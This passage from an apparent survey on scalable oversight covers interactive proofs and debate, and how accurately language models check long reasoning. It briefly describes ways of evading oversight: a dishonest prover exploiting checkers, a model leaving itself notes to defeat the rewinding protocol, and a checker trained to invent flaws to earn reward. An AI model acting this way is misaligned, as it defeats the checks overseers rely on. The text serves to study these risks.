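This would not help with arguments that are both fragile and informal, such as the claim that none of a contract's 500 clauses is harmful. Assessing each clause takes human judgement, and one harmful clause makes the claim false, so the sensitivity is 500. Unless Bob can recognise the harmful clause himself, the judge has to read almost the whole contract.

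## Proofs checked by random questions to one prover

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only calculates weights and draws sub-claims at random, which the judge could almost do alone. An interactive proof removes Bob. The judge asks Alice, who may be lying, random questions and accepts or rejects her claim based on her answers. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have found ways to use such questions to check computations far too large for the judge to run. The methods turn a computation into equations between polynomials, so that a single false step makes almost any random check fail.

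### The sum-check protocol

The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It lets a judge verify the sum of a polynomial over every setting of its variables to 0 or 1 without adding up the terms.

Take the formula from the earlier section on debate, in which "x or y" is true and z differs from y, and ask how many of the eight settings satisfy it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, and "z differs from y" becomes y + z − 2yz. The product

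g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(y + z − 2yz)

is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over the eight settings is the count, which is 3. Alice and the judge do all arithmetic modulo 101, a prime, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. Alice claims that the total is 3. She adds up g over all values of y and z, and sends the result, x + 1. The judge puts in x = 0 and x = 1, and checks that the two values, 1 and 2, add up to 3.
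2. The judge picks a random value for x from 0 to 100, say 10. Alice's polynomial gives 11, so she must now show that g(10, y, z) adds up to 11. She sends 10 − 9y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1.
3. The judge picks y = 7, which gives −53, or 48 modulo 101. Alice sends 33 − 18z, whose values at 0 and 1 are 33 and 15, and these add up to 48.
4. The judge picks z = 20. Alice's last polynomial gives 77. The judge works out g(10, 7, 20) directly, also gets 77, and accepts.

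Suppose Alice claims that the total is 4. If she sends x + 1, she fails the first check, so she has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1, which agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0. If the judge picks x = 10, her polynomial gives 21 instead of 11, and she has another false claim to defend. Two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. Since g has degree 1 in x, 2 in y and 1 in z, the judge accepts Alice's false claim with probability at most (1 + 2 + 1)/101, or about 4%.

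A larger prime makes the risk negligible. With 100 variables and degree at most 3 in each, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the judge needs only 100 rounds. A prime just above 2¹⁰⁰ is large enough to represent the largest possible count, and a false total then passes with probability below 300/2¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁷.

The random numbers replace Bob, who pointed to the half containing the lie in the debate about primes. A judge who chose halves by coin toss would almost never reach a single false term among 2¹⁰⁰. Random choices work in sum-check because the judge also chooses from values other than 0 and 1, and the lie shows up at nearly all of them.

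### From sums to PSPACE

Adi Shamir extended the method in 1992 to formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate, and so to all of PSPACE. "For every y" becomes the product of the values at y = 0 and y = 1. "There is a z" becomes a + b − ab, where a and b are the values at z = 0 and z = 1, which is 1 if either value is 1. The result is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

Each of these steps can double the degree in the other variables, and after 100 steps the polynomials would be too long to send. Extra rounds prevent this by replacing x² with x, which has the same value at 0 and 1. IP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time judge can settle by questioning one prover, and Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. So when every step is mechanical, one untrusted prover can convince a judge of as much as two debaters can.

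The obstacle is Alice's running time. For a computation that uses S bits of memory, it grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant multiple of S log S, as Chen, Hong and colleagues note in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (2026). Ignoring the constant, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 bits of memory.

### Delegating a computation

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum reduced the prover's running time to a polynomial in the length of the original computation. Their delegation protocol arranges the computation as a layered circuit and treats the gate values in each layer as values of a polynomial. Every gate takes its inputs from the layer below, so any value of one layer's polynomial is a sum over pairs of gates in that lower layer. A sum-check turns Alice's claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below it, and this repeats until the claim is about the input, which the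 judge already has.

A circuit of a million gates in 20 layers has about 50,000 gates per layer. Naming a gate takes 16 bits and naming a pair takes 32, so the judge goes through 20 sum-checks of about 32 rounds each. If the million gates form a single chain, there are a million layers and the protocol saves nothing. The wiring must also be regular enough for the judge to work from a short description of the circuit.

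Chen and colleagues handle longer computations that use limited memory. Alice cuts the computation into segments, and the judge checks only a few of them. Random sampling would usually miss a single false segment, so the protocol first adds conditions that the segments must meet together. If one segment is false, these conditions make many of them false. For a question of 1,024 bits, the method covers computations of about 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, steps (again ignoring constants). The judge's time stays polynomial in 1,024, but Alice still has to carry out all 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

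### Written proofs that the judge barely reads

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written proof that a judge can check by reading a few randomly chosen places. The PCP theorem, which several groups proved in the 1990s, states that every true claim in NP has a PCP of polynomial length in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, however long the proof is. The judge always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, the judge rejects anything Alice writes with probability at least one half, so she has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent checks.

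An ordinary written argument can't be checked this way because a flaw may be confined to one place. If a record has 1,000 entries that should each be 0 or 1, and one of them is 7, checking a few entries at random would probably miss it.

Alice can rewrite the record so that the 7 affects almost everything:

- She finds the polynomial f, of degree at most 999, whose values at 0, 1, …, 999 are the entries. She writes out its values at a million points, modulo a prime just above a million.
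- A number v is 0 or 1 exactly when v² − v = 0. All the entries are therefore valid exactly when f² − f is zero at 0, 1, …, 999, which means that f² − f = Zh, where Z = x(x − 1)…(x − 999) and h is a polynomial of degree at most 998.
- Alice writes out the values of h as well. The judge picks one of the million points, reads f and h there, and tests the equation.

If one entry is 7, the left side is 42 at that entry's position and the right side is zero. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree at most 1,998, so they agree at no more than 1,998 of the million points. The judge's single test therefore detects the error with probability at least 99.8%. Similar equations can express the rule that each step follows from earlier ones.

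The judge must also check that the tables come from low-degree polynomials, since Alice could write any numbers in them. Full constructions use polynomials in several variables, which the judge can test along random lines. The constructions then encode the table entries again so that the judge needs to read only a constant number of bits.

All this assumes Alice fixes the tables before the judge picks a point. Otherwise, she could choose values of f and h to satisfy the equation each time she is asked.

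### Why human judgement does not fit

In the last step of sum-check, the judge was able to work out g(10, 7, 20) because the judge knew the formula for g and could put in numbers other than 0 and 1. Suppose that in one step a person instead has to say whether a study has a clear flaw, given a description coded in bits. The person can answer for any real description, but not for one in which a bit has the value 10.

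There is always a polynomial that matches the person's answers to all possible questions. But finding its value at a random point can require every one of those answers, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them for 100-bit questions. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2009 that IP = PSPACE carries over if someone supplies the polynomial's values, but nobody knows how to get them for human judgement.

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. The result that debate can settle PSPACE questions relativises, but IP = PSPACE does not. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of UK AISI argued in 2025 that only relativising results are relevant to AI safety.

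No single-prover method can relativise for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) considered computations that query a random oracle many times and whose output depends on every answer being right. The judge then has to check every answer, as with the conjunctive arguments in the previous section.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* avoids this limit by restricting the computation. It represents a task as a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and oracle gates, where each oracle gate returns a human judgement on one question. The circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change later questions, but the answer to a changed question counts as wrong only if it is wrong for that question.

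In the caffeine review, overturning the majority takes 50 wrong answers out of 3,000, one for each of 50 studies. The review therefore tolerates up to 49 wrong answers, so ε is about 1.6%.

The computation has to tolerate errors only in the human answers. It can let a single error in an ordinary gate invalidate the result, as in a mathematical proof, because the polynomial methods check those gates.

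The simplest protocol applies when no question depends on an earlier answer:

1. Alice runs the computation and lists every question and answer. She then gives an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads only a few entries and rejects if the list is far from every list that would make the circuit accept. This proof ends with the judge naming the entries to read.
2. Alice reveals those entries. The judge puts the same questions to people and compares the answers.
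3. Alice uses the delegation protocol to prove that the circuit really asks those questions. Otherwise she could replace an awkward question with an easier one.

If Alice's claim is false, the correct list differs from every list the circuit accepts in more than a fraction ε of its entries, and the judge will probably notice this.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, Alice first sends a checksum of each level of questions. The checksums stop her from adjusting one level to suit another, and the judge runs a separate proximity proof for each level.

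The judge can use more human time to reduce its computing time, since a circuit that tolerates errors in 10% of answers also tolerates errors in 0.1%. Suppose the circuit has a million oracle gates. Ignoring constants, setting ε to 10% takes about 10 human answers, but the judge's computing time includes a term of 100,000 times the circuit's depth. Setting ε to 0.1% takes about 1,000 answers and reduces that term to 1,000 times the depth.

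Cryptography reduces the judge's computation further. Alice uses a hash function to condense her list into a short fingerprint, so that she can later reveal any entry but not change it. She then proves that she knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the circuit accept, and the judge checks 2/ε random entries. For ε = 1%, this means 200 questions, and if more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the judge misses all of the wrong ones at most 13% of the time. The guarantee fails if Alice can find two lists with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers believe is infeasible but have not proved.

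*How to Avoid Debate* also has a protocol that needs no robustness and in which the judge asks the oracle only one question. Alice commits to one polynomial that gives her questions and another that gives the answers. The judge compares the second polynomial with the oracle's reply at one random point, and if any answer is false, the two almost always differ. This requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that can answer at any point. A database can be extended to such a polynomial in a standard way, so the method could check work that relies on a fixed copy of the web, but not work that relies on human opinion.

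### Rewinding the prover

A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask it another. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first. This has the same effect as cross-examining separate copies of a debater, and Guan and colleagues build a protocol on it.

Alice runs the computation, records the value of every gate and encodes the record in an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in many places. She keeps the encoded record instead of sending it. To read each symbol, the judge restores Alice to the moment just after she fixed the record and asks for that symbol. She can't adapt her answer to the other questions, so the judge can treat her answers as symbols from a proof written down in advance, without needing a hash function.

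The judge first checks that the record obeys the circuit's rules, then picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random and compares their recorded answers with people's answers. For ε = 1%, that is 180 questions, and a false claim passes with probability at most 1/3. Seven runs, with 1,260 questions in all, reduce this bound to 1 in 2,187.

The table compares the rewinding protocol with the four from *How to Avoid Debate*, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input and output, S the number of gates, D the depth, ℓ the number of oracle gates and d the number of levels of questions.

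| Protocol | Questions to the oracle | Judge's time | Honest prover's time | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of questions | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | Polynomial in S | Any prover |
| Several levels | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Polynomial in S | Any prover |
| With hashing | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial in S | Provers with limited computation |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | Polynomial in S | Provers with limited computation |
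| Rewinding | 1/ε | n + 1/ε, after reading the circuit once | S + 1/ε | Any prover without outside memory |

Guan and colleagues also relax the definition of robustness. *How to Avoid Debate* requires the circuit to be robust on every possible input. A majority vote doesn't meet that requirement, because 151 favourable studies out of 300 would be a fragile result. The rewinding protocol requires robustness only on the input at hand, so it covers the review with 200 favourable studies.

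However, the rewinding protocol's guarantee fails if any record of the earlier questions survives outside the saved state. A model that could write to a file or send messages could leave itself notes. The estimates of computation also leave out saving and restoring, although each restore copies the model's state.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier like the one in the 2018 debate experiment, which identifies a handwritten digit from six pixels. Their circuits ran it on as many as 67 million random six-pixel views of one image and took the majority answer. The majority answer would stay the same even if about 31% of the individual answers were wrong, so about 76 random questions to the prover were enough to make the risk of a false acceptance less than one in a trillion. For the largest circuit, the judge took about an eighth of the time needed to evaluate the circuit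 directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses but doesn't show that anyone needs it for this task. As Guan and colleagues point out, a judge could estimate a simple majority without a prover, using about as many random views as the protocol does. They also chose 50 images for which the majority was clear. The protocol becomes useful when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but they have not yet tested it on such a circuit.

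### When people answer inconsistently

These protocols treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, so they do not account for a person who answers carelessly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a human judge who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but each one is another chance for a true claim to be wrongly rejected.

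The rewinding protocol uses 180 questions, so even a 1% rate of inconsistent answers would make the judge reject most true claims. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but this works only if ε is well above the rate at which people contradict themselves.

Smaller checks may help people make fewer mistakes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person verifies the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Five randomised checks meet the error targets, while spending the same total effort on multiplying the matrices out does not. Zhang and colleagues assumed how demanding each task would be rather than testing it on people.

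### With and without an opponent

Doubly-efficient debate can settle even a fragile argument with one human answer, but it needs an opponent that is able and willing to find the false step. The guarantees of the single-prover protocols hold even if every available model is dishonest.

In exchange, the judge must have a complete description of the computation before the proof starts. Alice can propose and defend a plan for studying caffeine in a debate, but in these protocols she can only prove what happens when someone follows a plan that the judge already has. She can't construct an obfuscated argument, because she doesn't choose the steps. But the protocols also don't cover tasks that people can't yet describe how to do, a limitation that *How to Avoid Debate* lists as an open problem.

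The requirement of robustness is just as restrictive. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But simple repetition doesn't help with a conjunctive argument. If we ask 101 people about each clause of the 500-clause contract, where any one clause could be harmful, we get 50,500 answers. Only 51 wrong answers about a single clause are enough to change the verdict, so ε is only about 0.1%. One run of the rewinding protocol would then need about 1,800 human answers, while asking one person about every clause takes 500.

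## How accurately language models check long reasoning

People can't answer thousands of questions about every long document, so developers often have a language model do the checking. No theorem guarantees how accurate such a checker is. Researchers measure its accuracy on solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, in which experts have already marked the errors.

### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

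An outcome checker gives a whole solution one score. To train it, developers collect solutions to problems with known answers, label each solution by whether its final answer is right, and train a model to predict the label. Labeling takes little work because nobody has to read the solutions. This method doesn't work for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to compare.

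A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning, so labels based only on the final answer can mark flawed solutions as good. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read 1,700 solutions with correct final answers. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions to school maths problems from GSM8K and in 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

A process checker, or process reward model, scores every step. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that predicts whether the step just completed is correct. They can train the checker on steps labelled by people, such as those in the public data set PRM800K, but these labels are expensive.

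Math-Shepherd, an early process checker, was trained on automatically generated labels. A language model finished the solution several times from each step, and the step's label was the share of attempts that reached the right answer. If six out of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak model may fail after a valid one.

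A third option is to prompt a general language model to criticise the solution. The model needs no special training, and it can reason at length about a step before judging it.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench tests all of these except outcome checkers. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. The task is to identify the first wrong step or determine that there is none. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is correct.

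The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could see a reference solution. Three of them judged each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more judged it until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, so the test leaves out many of those hardest to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed only 48% of the time.

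| Checker | GSM8K: first error located | GSM8K: correct solution accepted | Omni-MATH: first error located | Omni-MATH: correct solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (critic) | 89% | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 82% | 95% | 56% | 68% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 70% | 91% | 45% | 66% |
| Process checker trained on PRM800K | 53% | 95% | 30% | 86% |
| Math-Shepherd | 32% | 92% | 14% | 73% |

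GPT-4o located the first error in 45% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. It may have rejected some of the other 55% but named the wrong step. Naming the wrong step matters less to a judge who only wants a verdict than to a debater who must point to one step.

The checker trained on human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd, although they were also built on different language models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds human labels important for this test. A checker trained on machine-made labels scored very low, and the model with the best overall result used additional large-scale step labels.

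In ProcessBench, flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps for GSM8K problems and 8.6 for Omni-MATH problems, and checkers generally did worse on Omni-MATH. But the Omni-MATH problems are also harder, so the results can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. In many flawed solutions, the first error came within the first six steps, so ProcessBench is a poor test of whether checkers can find errors late in an argument.

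Checking steps in order can also locate an error later than the step where it began. Suppose step 2 of a solution relies on a plausible but wrong reading of a definition, and step 9 reaches an absurd result. A checker that tests whether each step follows from the ones already accepted may not flag an error until step 9. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this as a gap between where an error becomes visible and where it began.

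### What happens as the reasoning gets longer

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length more directly. Its test, DeltaBench, has 1,236 examples of the working that reasoning models write before they answer questions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The examples average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. GPT-4 helped divide each example into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with master's degrees or doctorates marked the errors.

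DeltaBench asks the checker to find every faulty section, not just the first. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections on average, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. The reasoning model o1-preview found 28%, and 31% of those it flagged were faulty.

Critics did best on examples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000. The performance of process checkers varied less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to their scoring one section at a time instead of judging the whole text. But process checkers scored lower overall, and the best one found 30% of the faulty sections, with a precision of 35%.

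A process checker can still help a judge decide what to read. He et al. ranked the sections of each example by the checker's score and looked at the five lowest. With the best checker, these included 83% of the faulty sections that five picks could have caught. With the weakest, they included 65%, so part of the success probably comes from examples with few sections or many errors.

Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a mistaken strategy. Models were also worse at criticising their own work than that of other models. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own reasoning.

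These results date from early 2025, and current models may do much better. Even the longest example is short compared with the million-step arguments in earlier sections.

### Missed errors and false alarms on harder problems

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more difficult test built from solutions by stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematical experts, most with advanced degrees, labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and three rounds of review followed. The work took more than 500 hours, about 16 minutes per step.

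A step counted as wrong if it lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and 42% of the steps were wrong by this strict standard. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but wrote only four entirely correct solutions out of 72.

Checkers that scored well on ProcessBench did badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process checker, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 checkers on Hard2Verify, at 69.7.

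Pandit and colleagues also had the checkers judge every step. For each checker, they averaged its accuracy on sound steps with its accuracy on wrong steps in two ways, and published both results. Readers can calculate the separate error rates from these two averages.

| Checker | Wrong steps missed | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
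| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% |

The weaker checkers rarely rejected correct solutions because they accepted nearly every solution. A developer who tested them only on correct solutions would think they were excellent. GPT-5's error rates for rejecting correct solutions and accepting incorrect ones averaged about 13%.

At least 81% of the correct solutions passed Gemini's check, whereas a correct solution of nine steps would pass only about 32% of the time if Gemini's false alarms were independent. So the false alarms must be concentrated in certain solutions, and some may be on sound steps in solutions that also contain errors. Multiplying per-step error rates is therefore too pessimistic, as it is when errors in the arguments themselves are clustered. Assuming the same clustering in solutions of 1,000 steps would be risky.

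Some of the missed errors were gaps in the argument rather than wrong statements. In one solution, Gemini proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude covered only one of the cases. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted both steps.

Stronger models also made errors that were harder to catch. All three models that wrote solutions detected Claude's mistakes most easily, while GPT-5 and Gemini were both worst at detecting Gemini's. This matches what Iyengar reported for programs and unit tests. However, on most problems each model correctly judged a larger share of its own steps than it had written correctly, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

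### Checking research proofs and deceptive proofs

Tests from 2026 more closely match how mathematicians read proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) distinguishes fatal errors, which break the proof, from errors the author could repair. The checker has to find the first fatal error and any repairable errors before it. Nothing after that fatal error affects the checker's score.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid. A checking agent that examined each step failed to verify three of the valid ones. Strict checking can go wrong when a proof omits facts that experts assume. In one of the math problems, specialists assume that a certain group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, but a checker that accepts only what is written may treat the omission as a gap. The sample is too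 small to give a reliable error rate.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) found a similar trade-off in research-level computational mathematics. For proofs in ordinary language, its grading procedure reduced the number of wrong proofs accepted by a factor of up to 2.5, but it also rejected more correct proofs, and its overall agreement with human graders did not improve. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm. A developer who uses the grades to train a model may prefer rejecting some correct proofs to rewarding wrong ones.

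Models made the errors in ProcessBench, DeltaBench and Hard2Verify by accident, so those errors correspond to blind sampling. A dishonest prover would search for an error that the checker overlooks. To address this, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, supplement expert-graded solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with convincing false proofs generated through repeated self-criticism. According to the study of 21 research proofs, false proofs in formal-sounding language can also easily deceive language models when the mathematics is unfamiliar.

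### Criticising the criticism

A checker can learn to reject flawed proofs for the wrong reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered this problem when they trained a model to grade proofs in ordinary language. Experts gave each training proof a score s of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The checker wrote a list of problems and its own score s′, and earned a reward of

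1 − |s′ − s|.

Because this reward depends only on the score, the checker could invent a flaw in a proof that deserved 0, give the proof 0 and still receive the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the criticism. Experts graded a set of the checker's reports on whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these grades, and the researchers then multiplied the checker's reward by the predicted grade. The checker now lost reward for inventing a flaw even when its score was right.

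The average grade of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the checker was trained to get high grades from it, so the increase is weaker evidence that the reports improved than the same increase in grades from experts would have been.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs. It had to grade its own proof as well, and the reward combined the two tasks:

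0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

If the model's proof deserves a score of 0, the model gets no reward for rating it perfect, but a reward of 0.24 for describing the flaws correctly and rating it 0. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate checker could easily find the flaws.

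As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling:

1. The checker writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier examines each report that lists a flaw, several times, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no report identifies a real flaw, the proof gets 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard it or send it to an expert.

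Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, because the checker only has to examine the disputed step, like a judge in a debate. A labelling procedure that relies on this replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if the checker always misses some kind of error, the procedure labels proofs with that error as correct, and the next checker learns to accept them.

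For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 reports checking each proof, or 4,096 reports before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks.

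DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 competition-style problems, but this comparison is less convincing because DeepSeekMath-V2's own checker assigned the grades, and the model had been trained to score well with earlier versions of that checker.

### What more computation buys

A developer can spend extra computation on one long check or on many short ones. On Hard2Verify, longer checks helped. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest improved gpt-oss-120B's score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6, and the smaller gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B hardly improved its score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that several short checks can't replace a long one because the checker has to work through the steps in order.

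Yet DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on many repeated checks, and the difference may lie in how it combined them. Suppose each quick check has an independent 10% chance of detecting a particular flaw. Out of 16 checks, at least one will detect it 81% of the time, but a majority almost never will, so a majority vote would usually discard any correct objection. If a second checker examines each objection instead, a rare correct one can survive. The second checker also filters out false alarms, which would otherwise add up over many checks, as they do over many steps.

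*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) turns this into a general method called OSVerify. One part proposes possible errors and another tests each proposal, up to 30 times. The paper applies the method to two existing checkers on Hard2Verify. The first uses a debate between several models. The second, from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), rewrites a proof as separate blocks and checks them one by one. The table gives the share of wrong solutions caught when the checker may reject no correct solutions, or at most 5% of them.

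| Existing checker | Correct solutions it may reject | Caught by voting | Caught by OSVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between models | None | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Debate between models | 5% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Block by block | None | 0% | 92.6% |
| Block by block | 5% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

The 0% probably arises because at least one correct solution drew as many objections as the wrong ones, so the only way to avoid false alarms was to accept every solution. Allowing a few false alarms removes most of the difference between the methods. Training can also reduce the computation that checking requires. In another comparison, trained and untrained versions of OSVerify both caught 58% of wrong solutions, but the trained version used just over a quarter of the computation.

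### Declining to answer

A checker that is unsure can decline to give a verdict. This leaves some questions for people or a stronger model, but makes the remaining answers more reliable. Coverage is the share of questions that the checker answers.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used one language model as a prover and another as a verifier. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims. On each of up to 12 turns, the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it, because a prover that changes its answer under questioning may have been guessing.

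On GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, the system reported answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of these were correct. The answers it withheld were correct about 30 percentage points less often, so accuracy on all the questions together was about 77%. Withholding almost a quarter of its answers therefore raised accuracy on the rest by about seven points. The system used roughly three model calls per question.

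GPT-5.4 with a smaller verifier from the same family was more selective. It reported 43% of its answers on GPQA Diamond, and 97.6% of those were right, compared with about 78% of all its answers. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the 97.6% figure reflects about two wrong answers out of 85.

The method depends on the verifier's knowledge of the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the accepted answers from weak pairs of models were sometimes only as accurate as the rejected ones, or even less accurate. A developer can detect this on questions with known answers, but not on new ones. Since each answer rests on a few short claims, the experiment also doesn't show how well a model can detect that it has lost track of a long argument.

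### Debates with limited judges

In Barnes and Christiano's 2020 debates, people argued both sides. In later experiments, language models argue, and the judge is a weaker model or a person without expertise. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. When the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random, debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. Random assignment makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

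Debate improved on a judge answering the question alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, although giving the judge the article worked at least as well. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage. Extra turns of debate also made little difference. Some of the articles were long, but the debaters could quote the relevant passages, so the article tasks mainly required finding evidence rather than following many dependent steps.

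Kenton and colleagues also let the arguing model choose its own side. The judge was as likely to agree with a wrong choice as with a right one in consultancy, but was better at rejecting wrong choices in debate. This difference is important if the verdicts are used as a training signal.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a judge that can already see everything. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a grid. A critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed each solution. The study scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

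| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair, to 7.3 points, but the gain remained significant. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

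Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing from debate, the critic was about as accurate as the judge. Those judges also checked the solution much less often after hearing from a critic, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they studied only five pairs.

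Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single criticism provided nearly all the benefit. This may be because the tasks involved programs. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, and the judge can test that input without following the rest of the argument. A critic of an obfuscated argument has no such input to offer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and language-model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology that are unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic aircraft policy and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The experiments used 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from language models.

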